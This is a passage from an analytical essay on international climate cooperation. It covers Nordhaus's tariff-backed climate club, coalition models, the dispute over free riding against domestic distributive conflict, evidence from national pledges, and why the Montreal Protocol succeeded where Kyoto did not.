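Nordhaus proposes a climate club, a group of states that cut emissions together and make staying out expensive by putting tariffs on states that do not join. In his version, members agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can reach with a tax, a permit market or both. They charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members and trade with each other without penalty.

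Most earlier proposals would have taxed imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. Nordhaus objects that such a tax misses most of an outsider's emissions. American coal-fired power stations are a large source of carbon dioxide, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a tax on the carbon in its exports would barely affect those stations' emissions. Nordhaus prefers a flat tariff on all goods. It is less closely tied to carbon, but he wants it to change a government's decision about joining, and it doesn't need to track carbon closely to do that.

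He illustrates the effect with the United States, assuming all other rich countries have joined a club with a price of $25 a tonne. The figures are net gains in billions of dollars a year.

| Club's tariff on outsiders | United States stays out | United States joins | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| 4% | −8.6 | 35.5 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, joining would cost the United States $11.6 billion more in emissions cuts and spare it only $3.4 billion more in damage. A 4% tariff would cost it $15.6 billion if it stayed out, while joining would let it gain $36.7 billion from tariffs on the remaining outsiders.

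That last sum overstates how attractive the club would be once it had grown, because the tariff income disappears when there are no outsiders left to charge. But Nordhaus also estimates that, with a tariff of just 2%, the United States would lose $10 billion a year as the only country outside the club, more than the $8.2 billion it would save by staying out.

Nordhaus then ran simulations with 15 countries and regions, four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%. No region joined without a tariff at any of the four carbon prices.

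| Club's carbon price | Cut in emissions if all join | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All 15 regions with a tariff of 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | 9 regions with a 1% tariff, all 15 with 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | About 3 regions with a 2% tariff, 13 with 6% |
| $100 | 72% | About 4 regions with a 9% tariff, and not all 15 even with 10% |

The regions most likely to join had low carbon use, cheap cuts, high climate damages and a lot of trade. Canada joined in 88% of the simulations that had a tariff, the European Union in 83%, the United States in 70%, China in 63% and South Africa in 45%. Nordhaus also ran some simulations without a tariff, starting with the countries that had accepted limits under Kyoto, and the coalition collapsed in all of them.

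The club fails at $100 because joining becomes much more expensive, while the tariff hurts outsiders no more than before. Nordhaus sets the club's price equal to the social cost of carbon in every simulation. A country that bears a tenth of the damage would have to raise its own price from $2.50 to $25 to join a $25 club, and from $10 to $100 to join a $100 club. Since the cost of cuts rises with the square of the price, joining the $100 club has about 16 times the net cost. A club facing very severe damage would therefore probably achieve more by aiming below the efficient price. At middling tariffs, the simulated club with a $100 target ended with a lower average price worldwide than the one with a $50 target, because so few regions joined it.

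The cost of cuts matters a good deal in a club with penalties, unlike in the treaty without them. Participation in the $50 and $100 clubs changed considerably when Nordhaus varied this cost by a factor of three, but participation hardly changed when he varied how the damage was distributed among countries.

In his January 2021 presentation with Brunnermeier, Nordhaus suggested a club with a carbon price of perhaps $50 and a tariff of 3%, below the roughly 5% that the 2015 simulations had needed at that price. Later that year, his *Climate Club Futures* (2021) extended the model from one period to many and added technical progress. In this model, tariffs alone could not persuade countries to make very expensive cuts, and with rapid progress in clean technology alone, countries still free-rode on each other. Together the two could meet the goals that governments had set, a result repeated in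 his *Dynamic climate clubs* (2021). *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes combining them. Every member would commit to net-zero emissions, a uniform tariff would back the carbon dioxide club, and only developed countries would be asked to subsidise breakthrough technologies.

Some evidence suggests that governments respond to tariffs as the model assumes. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state in the coming presidential election. President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Barrett recounts this episode as a sign that a credible threat can enforce a treaty. The ozone treaty also restricted trade with non-members.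 But giving up a steel tariff is a much smaller sacrifice than rebuilding an energy system.

### Retaliation, domestic politics and cleaner air

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate against the club's tariffs. Retaliation would let an outsider recover some of its losses and make membership less attractive. He wants countries to amend trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but the countries most likely to retaliate would also have to accept the amendment.

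Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (2025), drop the assumption. In their model, a core group of countries founds the club, others decide whether to join, and those that stay out can retaliate with trade taxes. They look for the highest carbon price at which every country still joins. If the European Union and the United States are the founders, that price is $53 a tonne and global emissions fall by 18.6%. If China is also a founder, the price rises to $89 and emissions fall by 28%, about two-thirds of the reduction a perfect worldwide carbon price would achieve.

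A club can therefore still work if outsiders retaliate, provided that its founders buy enough of the world's exports. With the European Union as the only founder, it would achieve about a third of the ideal cut. Of the three cases, this is the closest to the present situation, since the United States has left the Paris Agreement and China has not offered to found a club. In the model, outsiders can respond only through trade, whereas a real government could also threaten to withdraw military protection or cut off supplies of a vital mineral.

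It is also uncertain whether the founders would impose the tariffs. Barrett doubts that trade penalties strong enough to work would be credible, or that other countries would see them as legitimate. Nordhaus himself warns that the danger to the world trading system is serious, and that a club is worth having only if its climate benefits justify the risk.

Nordhaus also assumes that each country acts as a single person pursuing its national economic interest. He says he leaves out party politics, ideology and short-sightedness, so his formula fits some countries badly. Sweden produces less than 1% of world output, so if the social cost of carbon is $25 a tonne, the formula implies it should charge less than 25 cents a tonne. In 2019 it charged $127 on 40% of its emissions, which averages about $51 across all of them. Norway and Switzerland also averaged more than $30. These countries are too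 small to affect the world average much, but they show that the domestic cost of carbon is a poor guide to what some governments will do.

The model also omits the domestic side benefits of cutting emissions, such as cleaner air. Suppose each tonne cut in the ten-country example also brought $15 worth of cleaner air to the country that made the cut. Each country would then set a carbon price of $25 on its own instead of $10, while the efficient price would rise only from $100 to $115. Countries acting alone would therefore charge more than a fifth of the efficient price instead of a tenth. The limit of three members would not change, because a country gets the cleaner air from its own cuts whether or not it belongs to a treaty. Nordhaus therefore probably underestimates how much countries will do without a treaty, but the omission does not undermine his explanation of why large treaties are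 unstable.

### What newer coalition models change

Economists have spent three decades looking for ways to enlarge Barrett's small coalitions. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues review these attempts in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026). When costs and benefits take the usual quadratic form, Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis found that a treaty can have at most four members, however many countries there are. Pavlova and de Zeeuw found that large coalitions can form when countries differ, but only by including members that add little to the total cut in emissions.

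Paying countries to join makes a larger difference. In Dutta and Mateen's model (*Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency*, 2025), a club without payments has at most three members. If members can pay outsiders, the club grows to half of all countries, and if outsiders can also contribute, every country may join. *Side payments*, a simulation study, finds that one or two large emitters could start a club that grows to cover much of the world's emissions, as long as the benefits of cuts are about three times the costs. The payments would total tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

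Nordhaus rules out such payments because he thinks they make coalitions unstable. If three regions split a gain of 300 equally, two of them can then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. Any new division can be undone the same way. The argument assumes that a majority can rewrite the bargain, but parties to the UN climate convention decide by consensus. Two large countries could still make a separate deal outside the convention. The size of the payments seems a more serious obstacle, because a government would have to persuade its voters to fund emissions cuts in rival economies.

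Other models attach a cost to leaving. Grabisch and colleagues find that this can enlarge the stable coalition, and *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a fund that pays members refunds for cutting their emissions, so a country that leaves loses the refunds. Like the tariff, both devices make a country lose more by staying out. Both also have the familiar problem that a country must first agree to be bound by them. Bourany (2024) studies the best design for a club when countries differ and can leave, and concludes that including more countries requires a lower carbon tax, much like the trade-off Barrett saw in Kyoto.

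A few models give more hopeful results for treaties without penalties. In Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis's model, a government thinking of leaving considers whether others would follow. In Barrett's original model, that government assumes everyone else will stay, which may make leaving look safer than it is. Karp and Sakamoto assume that countries cannot make lasting commitments but can talk to one another and form beliefs about what would happen if they reopened negotiations. An effective agreement can emerge in their model, though it depends on what governments expect of each other.

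## The objection that governments do not behave like free riders

Nordhaus and Barrett worked out what self-interested governments would do about emissions. The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger asked whether real governments behave that way. The title of their article, *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), refers to the prisoners' dilemma. Like the households around the lake, each party in a prisoners' dilemma does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would gain if all cooperated.

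Aklin and Mildenberger argue that climate policy mostly results from distributive conflict, the struggle within a country between a policy's winners and losers. On this view, a government cuts emissions when wind-turbine makers and worried voters have more power at home than coal companies and their workers, and what other countries do matters much less.

### Three predictions and the record

Aklin and Mildenberger reason that if free riding decides the outcome, governments will not adopt costly climate policies until some institution monitors other countries and punishes those that hold back. But governments have adopted such policies with and without a treaty. Finland began taxing carbon in 1990, and Norway and Sweden in 1991, before any state had signed the framework convention. No climate treaty since then has contained a penalty that governments had much reason to fear, yet carbon taxes,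 permit markets and subsidies for wind power have spread.

If governments were free riders, they would also reciprocate, doing more when others do more and less when others do less. Aklin and Mildenberger find little sign of this, and they doubt that the companies and voters whom governments must satisfy care much about reciprocity. Some cases suggest otherwise. The European Community dropped its carbon tax when other rich countries refused to match it, and Canada told its negotiators at Kyoto to tie their target to that of the United States. In 2010 the European Union promised to cut emissions by 20% whatever others did, and by 30% if they acted too. It never moved to the 30% target, so both sides of the debate can cite the pledge.

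The last prediction that critics draw from the free-rider theory is that other states will copy a pivotal state that pulls out. Their main counterexample is the American rejection of the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. The European Union, Japan and Canada all ratified the protocol the following year, and the EU opened the first large carbon market in 2005. Australia was the only other large industrialised country to stay out, and it joined in 2007.

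The American exit still weakened the protocol. To take effect, the treaty needed members that had produced 55% of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, and the United States had produced about 36%. The remaining large emitters could therefore demand concessions, which is how Canada and Japan got their generous forest credits.

Even the American decision fits both theories. In its 1997 resolution, the Senate objected that developing countries would be exempt, which is a complaint about free riding. But the resolution's lead sponsor, Robert Byrd, represented West Virginia, a coal-mining state that stood to lose from a limit on carbon whether or not China accepted one.

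### What the standard model implies

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, object that standard models of collective action do not imply that governments will reciprocate or that they will fail to act without a treaty. If they are right, evidence against those two predictions does not count against the models.

Nordhaus's model supports the objection insofar as each country sets its policy regardless of other countries' cuts. When each of the model's ten equal countries acts alone, it sets a carbon price of $10 whether the other nine charge nothing, $10 or $100. Such a government acts without a treaty, ignores what its neighbours do and carries on when a large emitter pulls out. It is still free riding, because the best price for the ten countries together is $100. Finland's 1990 carbon tax is therefore evidence against the model only if the tax was higher than Finland's own interest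 justified.

In the model, a country can even cut more when others cut less, instead of copying them. Suppose the value to one country of cutting a further tonne falls by 10 cents for every million tonnes cut anywhere, while the cost of a further tonne rises by $1 for every million tonnes the country cuts itself. If the value falls at rate *s* and the cost rises at rate *c*, the country makes up a fraction *s*/(*c* + *s*) of the cuts others drop. Here that fraction is one eleventh, so if the United States abandoned 110 million tonnes of cuts, this country would add 10 million of its own.

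The expectation that other members will leave when one does comes from agreements held together by threats, like the one among households facing the cost of a $4,600 septic tank. In Barrett's one-off model, the nine remaining countries only lower their price from $100 to $90. The Kyoto Protocol's survival is therefore good evidence against the fear that a treaty must collapse when a large emitter leaves, but hardly any evidence against Nordhaus's explanation of why carbon prices are so low.

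In their reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) maintain that nobody has yet produced the evidence. Their demand is fair, because a theory that allows for both action and inaction, with or without a treaty, has to rule something out. Nordhaus's version does rule out some things, and some of them have happened. For example, Sweden's average carbon price was about 200 times what his formula implies.

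The theory of distributive conflict must meet the same demand. It can explain why a policy is strong or weak only if researchers measure each side's strength beforehand, rather than inferring who won from the policy itself. Aklin and Mildenberger conceded in 2020 that the two theories often predict the same behaviour.

### Observations that could separate the theories

Three accounts are in play, because free riding with reciprocal threats predicts different behaviour from free riding without them.

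| | Free riding, each country acting alone | Free riding held in check by reciprocity | Distributive conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country has no treaty to rely on | It acts as far as its own benefit justifies | It does little more than that | It acts if supporters of the policy are strong at home |
| A large emitter stops cutting | No change, or slightly more effort | It cuts less too | No change |
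| Other countries promise more | No change, or slightly less effort | It promises more too | No change |
| Other countries cut their emissions | It welcomes the cuts | It welcomes the cuts | It may try to prevent them if it sells fossil fuels |

The second and third rows can show whether reciprocity exists, but they are poor at distinguishing distributive conflict from simple free riding, because both explanations are consistent with no response at all.

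Policies that would benefit the country adopting them provide a better test. Suppose that closing a coal plant would cost its owners and workers $60 million and prevent $100 million of climate damage, only $10 million of it at home. The country would lose by closing the plant alone, so free riding can explain why it stays open. If closing it also gave nearby towns cleaner air worth $60 million, the country would gain $70 million at a cost of $60 million. Free riding could not then explain why the plant stayed open. The owners and workers probably had more political power than the people breathing the smoke. Many governments still subsidise petrol and diesel, which costs their own taxpayers money and pollutes their own air. This is hard to explain without distributive conflict.

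The same example shows how the two explanations can work together. In the first version, domestic losers have $60 million at stake and domestic winners only $10 million, because the other beneficiaries live abroad and cannot vote. If all $100 million in benefits fell at home, the winners could fully compensate the owners and workers and still be $40 million better off. Fossil-fuel interests may therefore win many domestic fights partly because most of the people who would gain from emissions cuts live in other countries. In a paper on climate policymaking, the political scientist Justin Melnick makes a related point, which he credits to Kennard and Schnakenberg, that disagreement within countries is compatible with free riding between them.

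### Owners of assets that climate policy would make worthless

A free rider wants other countries to cut their emissions, but some governments plainly hope they won't. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) cites Saudi Arabia's persistent efforts to undermine the IPCC report that set out the scientific basis for limiting warming to 1.5°C. A country that only wanted to avoid cutting its own emissions would have welcomed a report that might persuade others to cut theirs. Saudi Arabia had reason to oppose the report because emissions cuts anywhere reduce the value of Saudi oil.

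Colgan, Green and Hale divide the contestants by what they own. Oil fields, cattle farms and car plants are climate-forcing assets, which speed up warming and lose value when governments restrict emissions. Coastal property and fisheries are climate-vulnerable assets, which lose value when governments don't restrict emissions. Many owners have some of each, and some can change what they own more easily than others. A bank can sell its oil shares in an afternoon, but a coal miner may have to take a lower-paid job, and Saudi Arabia would take an enormous loss if it left the oil business.

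Most economic policy changes what people own at the margin, for instance by lowering some wages or raising some prices. Climate policy and climate change may each wipe out an asset altogether. The article calls the resulting struggle "existential politics", meaning that one side could completely lose something of central importance to it. People facing that prospect will fight a policy even if it would benefit their country as a whole. The five largest private oil companies were spending more than $200 million a year on lobbying over climate policy.

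The balance of power can also change over time, because wealth brings influence. A policy that shrinks the coal industry leaves it with less money and fewer workers to oppose the next policy. Delay has the reverse effect, since each new power station gives somebody another reason to resist later policies. Early domestic policies can therefore matter more than their direct emissions cuts suggest. A model that treats national interests as fixed leaves out this effect.

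The theory is better at explaining why opponents fight so hard than at predicting who will win. Norway is a large oil and gas exporter, yet it has one of the world's higher carbon prices. One possible reason is that its tax falls on fuel burned in Norway, while most of its oil and gas is burned abroad. A Norwegian carbon tax costs its oil and gas industry much less than a German ban on gas boilers would. Applying the theory therefore requires knowing which policies threaten which assets, not just how many oil wells a country has.

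The choice of theory affects what reformers should do. Parson, in *Focus Less on Collective Action, More on Delayed Benefits and Concentrated Opponents*, recommends starting in places where fossil-fuel interests are weak, designing policies that split those interests, and tying emissions cuts to benefits that people will notice soon. Colgan, Green and Hale add that governments have neglected to compensate the losers. They compare the abolition of slavery in Britain, where Parliament paid the slave owners, with abolition in the United States, where bargaining failed and civil war followed. None of these measures requires a treaty. But if most of the benefit of deep cuts goes abroad, a government that has bought off its coal companies will still have a national reason to cut less than the world needs.

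### Whether other countries answered American pledges

*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (Houser, Larsen and Greenstone, 2023) looks for reciprocity in countries' climate pledges. It calculates a "Climate Reciprocity Ratio", the number of tonnes the rest of the world pledged to cut for every tonne the United States pledged to cut.

To measure each pledge, Houser and colleagues needed an estimate of what emissions would have been without it. Many developing countries had promised to stay a certain percentage below their own forecasts, but several of those forecasts were suspiciously high. So the researchers instead used growth rates that the International Energy Agency had projected in November 2014 and published on the day Presidents Obama and Xi announced the American and Chinese targets. Of the 99 countries in the sample, 77 had made pledges that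 the researchers could convert into tonnes. Twenty of those pledges required nothing beyond what the projections already implied.

| Pledges (million tonnes a year) | United States | Other countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Paris pledges, for 2030 | 1,350 | 5,256 | 3.9 |
| Updated pledges for 2030, compared with the first ones | 1,589 | 4,718 | 3.0 |
| Updated pledges for 2030, compared with 2019 projections | 2,258 | 5,750 | 2.5 |
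| Net-zero targets, for 2050 | 3,244 | 22,757 | 7.0 |

The last ratio holds if emissions would otherwise stay level after 2030. It rises to 10.8 if they would otherwise follow the agency's 2019 projections.

Houser and colleagues conclude that American commitments "appear to unlock" commitments elsewhere, but they also say that their estimates cannot be considered causal. That caveat deserves more weight than the conclusion, because the United States produces only roughly an eighth of the world's emissions. If every country promised the same percentage cut regardless of what the others did, the rest of the world would pledge seven tonnes for each American tonne. A ratio of 3.9 could therefore arise without reciprocity. The ratio for 2050 is higher largely because the American share of emissions is expected to shrink.

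Other estimates show how much the ratio depends on the method. Rhodium Group's *Calculating the Climate Reciprocity Ratio for the US*, from the research firm where Houser and Larsen work, puts it between 6.1 and 6.8. R Street Institute's *Are other countries reciprocating U.S. climate promises?* counts the changes that countries announced soon after President Biden's new target in 2021. The United States accounted for 71% of the newly promised cuts, which implies a ratio of 0.4. However, the count was made early in the round, before many countries had updated their pledges.

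The history of the negotiations is more suggestive than the ratio. The American and Chinese targets came out of nine months of talks between the two governments, and by the time the Paris conference opened a year later, 151 countries had announced theirs. But governments had agreed in 2013 to submit targets before Paris, so many of them would have announced one even without the American and Chinese targets.

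### Whether countries follow their peers

Rowan (2025), in *From Gridlock to Ratchet*, compared the targets that different governments updated for the 2021 Glasgow summit, so the evidence does not rest on a single American pledge. Governments tended to strengthen their targets more when their closest political partners, measured by shared membership of international organisations, had set strong targets at Paris. Rowan found no sign that strong targets among trading partners led a country to weaken its own.

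Van Coppenolle (2025), in *The Power of Peers*, measured ambition differently, by how much the world would warm if every country's pledge were as ambitious, with each country allowed the definition of fairness that suited it best. The second round of pledges moved closer together among countries in the same region, with similar levels of democracy, or with similar voting records at the UN General Assembly. Ambition diverged among countries with similar incomes, which is consistent with some of them free riding. Both studies find that pledges are related across borders, but Rowan found that shared membership of international organisations mattered, while Van Coppenolle found that it made no difference.

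Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, studied policies as well as promises. Using laws from 199 countries and the European Union between 1990 and 2024, Melnick found that a country was more likely to pass a climate law after a year in which others had passed many. Among 49 countries and the European Union, when the others' average score for policy strictness rose by one point on a ten-point scale, a country's own score rose by about 0.8 points the next year, after allowing for its existing trend.

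These correlations do not show that governments were responding to one another. In any given year, the average of all other countries is nearly the same for every country, so the method cannot easily separate a response to other countries from a response to something all countries experienced, such as cheaper solar panels or a new IPCC report. Melnick presents the results as a probe of the models' assumptions and makes no causal claim.

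In Melnick's own model, even a real positive response could coexist with free riding. One country chooses its climate policy first, and a second country observes that choice before making its own. Neither knows whether a green economy will pay off, but each has some private information. Large cuts by the first country reduce the value of further cuts, which tempts the second to do less. But they also reveal that the first country is optimistic, which encourages the second to do more. If the second country becomes confident enough that green investment will succeed, the encouragement is the stronger effect and both countries increase their efforts, although each still ignores the benefit its cuts bring to the other.

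Some of Melnick's evidence suggests that public concern matters more than free-rider models allow. Countries had stricter climate policies when more of their people considered climate change an important issue. The unclear-harm explanation would predict this, but so would distributive conflict, since concerned voters strengthen the side that wants stricter policy.

### Experiments on conditional pledges

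More than 120 countries have made part of their Paris pledge conditional on money from abroad or on action by others. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) tested whether such offers persuade the public in other countries. They surveyed over 10,000 people in ten large emitters, including the United States, China and India, in the week before the Glasgow summit.

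Respondents first read that countries would need to cut emissions by an average of 30% by 2030, and chose a figure for their own country. Later they learned of an imaginary foreign pledge and chose again. If someone had first picked 40%, the foreign country might unconditionally promise 30%, 40% or 50%, or it might promise 30% or 40% plus another 10 points if others did the same.

Only the unconditional promise of 50% raised the respondent's figure, and only slightly. Compared with a foreign promise of 40%, a promise of 30% lowered it, and so did an offer of 30% plus a conditional 10 points, although that could add up to the same 40%. Aklin and colleagues infer that the public cares less about other countries' behaviour than researchers commonly assume. But respondents did move towards the foreign figure in both directions, which is a weak form of reciprocity. The conditional offer failed,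 perhaps because people took it as a sign that the foreign government wasn't serious.

In another experiment, respondents chose between pledges for their own country. They generally preferred unconditional pledges up to about the 30% they had been told was necessary. For the most ambitious pledges, making the last 10 points conditional raised support by around five percentage points. People seemed willing to do what they saw as their country's share without waiting for others, but wanted others to act too before going further. This helps explain how a government can adopt moderate climate policies alone and still fail to agree to deep cuts.

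Another experiment had participants choose which of two developing countries should receive climate aid. Conditional pledges generally reduced support for a country unless it had also promised large unconditional cuts. Many poor countries make conditional pledges, so they may be putting off the voters who would have to pay for the aid.

Earlier surveys had produced conflicting results. Aklin and colleagues cite work by Tingley and Tomz in 26 countries, which found that people wanted more ambition when other countries did more but did not want less when others fell short. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout found that people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States did want reciprocity, mainly for reasons of fairness. Nobody in these experiments had to pay a higher fuel bill because of their answers, and a minister deciding on a coal phase-out hears from mine owners as well as from the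 public.

### After the American exits

The United States has now left the Paris Agreement twice, so researchers can look for copying again. Melnick compared how often other countries passed climate laws before and after the American elections of 2016 and 2020. After Donald Trump's victory in 2016, a country's chance of passing one in a given month fell by two percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero. After Joe Biden's victory in 2020, it rose by seven points, compared with an average of about 12%. The 2020 comparison gives most weight to the months nearest the election but extends about four years either way, so the pandemic and the Glasgow summit may have affected the result. Even so, other governments did not make up for the expected loss of American effort in 2016 or relax when they could expect more of it in 2020.

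The response to the exits of 2025 and 2026 looks similar so far. No country had followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement by early 2026, according to Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. If the withdrawal from the framework convention takes effect and nobody else leaves, the United States will be the only UN member outside it.

Whether other governments stay in the Paris Agreement is a weak test of whether they are doing less, because the agreement lets them do less without leaving, and by formally leaving they would lose a voice in the negotiations and some goodwill. There is some sign of weakness among those that stayed, as Imperial College London's *COP30* (2025) reports that many countries were late with their updated plans, though nobody has shown that the American exit caused the delays.

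The effects may also take time to appear. Resources argues that a long American absence could make other countries less willing to adopt ambitious policies, and that disappointing emissions cuts elsewhere could then make American politicians more sceptical about resuming their own. Governments expected the United States to return after it first left Paris, and it did within months. They have less reason to expect that now, because a future president who rejoined the convention could face a legal challenge over whether the Senate must approve it again.

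## Why the ozone treaty succeeded and the Kyoto Protocol did not

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Nearly every state has joined and complied, and by the mid-2000s world emissions of these chemicals had fallen by more than 95%. Ozone depletion was a frightening danger with a cheap remedy, and the treaty's members threatened to penalize states that stayed out. The treaty's success could therefore support either explanation of why climate treaties are weak, free riding or unclear harm.

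In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the United States largely decided the fate of both treaties and supported the one that served its interests. He compares estimates of each treaty's costs and benefits for the country.

| Billions of dollars | Montreal Protocol (1985 dollars) | Kyoto Protocol (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| US benefits under the treaty | 3,575 | 12 |
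| US benefits if it acted alone | 1,373 | 0 |
| US costs | 21 | 325 |

On these figures, the United States had reason to cut CFCs even if no other country did, but Kyoto would have cost the country more than it gained even if every member complied.

### Costs, benefits and the weakness of Kyoto

The low price of replacing CFCs can't fully explain why Montreal succeeded and Kyoto did not. Kyoto would have cost the United States about fifteen times as much as Montreal, but Montreal's expected benefits were about 300 times Kyoto's. (The table mixes 1985 and 1990 dollars, but prices rose by only about a fifth in between.) Even if Kyoto had cost the same $21 billion as Montreal, the United States would have lost $9 billion by complying. If Montreal had cost the same $325 billion as Kyoto, the United States would still have gained more than $3 trillion under the treaty and about $1 trillion by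 acting alone.

Kyoto's expected benefit was small partly because the damage estimates were modest and partly because the treaty would hardly have slowed warming. Sunstein's figures come from a 2000 book by Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who put the total damage from climate change at about $4 trillion in present value. They expected Kyoto to lower the temperature in 2100 by only 0.03°C, since it required small emissions cuts from rich countries and none from developing ones. That would save the world $96 billion, or 2.4% of the damage. The United States would get $12 billion of that, or an eighth. They expected 2.5°C of warming to cost the country only 0.45% of its output, compared with 2.83% for the richer European countries and 4.93% for India.

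The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, would prevent nearly all the damage from ozone depletion. The US Environmental Protection Agency expected skin cancer from ozone depletion to kill more than five million Americans by 2165, and expected a 50% cut in CFCs to reduce that number to 200,000.

The 300-fold gap in benefits is roughly the product of two differences. If the United States would have borne an eighth of all climate damage, it stood to lose about $500 billion, a seventh of what it expected to lose from ozone depletion. Kyoto would also have prevented only 2.4% of the climate damage, while Montreal would have prevented about 96% of the ozone damage, a share 40 times as large. Most of the gap therefore came from how little Kyoto would have achieved.

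Kyoto required little partly because deep cuts in fossil fuel use were expensive, and partly because China and India would not accept limits. If free riding keeps a treaty weak, it also keeps the treaty's benefits small, so Kyoto's $12 billion benefit is partly a result of the weakness that the comparison is meant to explain.

### How far the figures can be trusted

Negotiators did not have these exact figures. For Montreal, Sunstein cites an EPA analysis from 1988, the year after governments signed the treaty. Nordhaus and Boyer published their book three years after the Kyoto conference, though a year before President Bush rejected the protocol.

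Before Montreal, however, American officials had a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers, which found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far outweighed the cost of controls, using either the EPA's cost estimate or industry's. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, called the study a major break in the dispute within the Reagan administration. *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (DeCanio, 2003) also concludes that economic arguments played a significant role in the decision.

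The EPA's estimate of the treaty's benefits is very high compared with another that Sunstein gives. The EPA counted prevented deaths as far ahead as 2165 and discounted future benefits at a low rate. The other estimate, based on a 1997 Canadian study, stops at 2060. In that estimate, worldwide benefits are about $1.1 trillion, less than a third of the EPA's figure for the United States alone, and costs are $235 billion. The treaty is still a good bargain, but its benefits are about five times its costs instead of the EPA's 170 times.

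Even Clinton administration officials disagreed about Kyoto's costs. One official study estimated that the average family's energy bill would rise by $70 to $110 a year, while the Department of Energy thought electricity prices might rise by as much as 86%. Nordhaus and Boyer's cost estimates ranged from $91 billion with worldwide trading of emission permits to $852 billion with no trading between countries. Even their lowest estimate was more than seven times the expected American benefit.

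The world as a whole may have had more to gain. Barrett's *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (1998) cites an administration estimate that the last ton of cuts would cost $14 to $23 if every country took part and made the cheapest cuts first. Most estimates of the worldwide damage from a ton of emissions were about as high, so Kyoto could have been close to ideal for the world. But Barrett warned that the cost might be ten times higher in practice because some countries would probably stay out.

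Sunstein assumed the figure of zero benefit to the United States from acting alone; it did not come from the model. The United States would have made a large part of the cuts Kyoto required, so making its share alone would probably have brought it a few billion dollars in benefits, still far less than the cost.

Daniel Magraw, who worked for the US government from 1992 to 2001, argues in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008) that cost-benefit analyses of Kyoto are too speculative and incomplete to mean anything. Governments intended the protocol as the first of several agreements, and developing countries had refused to accept limits until rich countries showed that they would cut their own emissions. An estimate of Kyoto's benefits alone leaves out the benefits of any later agreements it might have made possible.

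Magraw also doubts that such analyses had much influence on American policy towards Kyoto. He points instead to a Congress hostile to regulation and a Bush administration with close ties to the oil industry. When one of his staff asked President Bush in 2001 why he would not sign the protocol, Bush reportedly replied that it "wouldn't be cool". Some of this is compatible with Sunstein's argument, because he claims only that officials had a rough sense of the costs and benefits. A senator could see without a model that Kyoto would be expensive and that it exempted China.

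In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan, then at the Congressional Budget Office, criticise the damage estimates because Nordhaus and Boyer in effect turned a small chance of catastrophe into a modest but certain loss. A government might instead treat emissions cuts as insurance and pay more than the average expected damage to avoid the worst outcomes.

That could have changed the American calculation, but only if Kyoto was cheap. If the treaty's benefits rise in proportion to the damage, the United States would have needed damage 27 times the estimate, or about 12% of its output, to break even at a cost of $325 billion. At $91 billion, damage of about 3.4% of output would have been enough.

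### What scientists knew in September 1987

The chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed in 1974 that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. A 1971 estimate had linked each 1% loss of ozone to 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. American consumers soon cut demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in most of them.

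All this happened years before anyone reported an ozone hole. Sunstein attributes the consumers' response partly to the vividness of skin cancer, but also notes that giving up spray cans was little hardship. People in most of Europe could read about the same theory but took little interest.

In 1985 scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had thinned by 40% since 1957. The following year, a major assessment by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. But when governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, researchers were still testing whether chlorine or changes in air movement had caused the thinning over Antarctica. Early results from research flights there, released two weeks later, pointed strongly to chlorine.

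In 1988, NASA's Ozone Trends Panel named CFCs as the primary cause of ozone depletion. Sunstein lists the panel's conclusion among the findings that helped prepare the way for the treaty, but the panel reported after the treaty was signed.

Governments agreed at Montreal to halve their use of CFCs while the cause of the ozone hole was still in question. They negotiated Kyoto two years after the IPCC had found a discernible human influence on the climate, so proof of the cause was not obviously weaker at Kyoto than at Montreal. Magraw is right that much more was uncertain about climate change, including how much the planet would warm and how that would affect each region. The harm from ozone loss was also easier to picture, as Ungar's work on the hole's public image suggests. Early warnings about skin cancer may have helped the treaty more than proof of what had caused the hole.

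The 50% cut did not follow from the evidence either. The United States had proposed a 95% cut and the European Community a freeze. Edward Parson, in a history of the negotiations that Sunstein quotes, attributes the size of the cut mainly to a group of activist American officials who held to an extreme position for months despite growing opposition at home and abroad.

### Substitutes and the companies that made them

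Governments' positions on ozone followed the interests of their chemical companies fairly closely. Britain earned foreign currency from exporting CFCs, and its government listened to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers. Britain helped lead the opposition to strict controls, and European officials accused the Americans of "scare-mongering".

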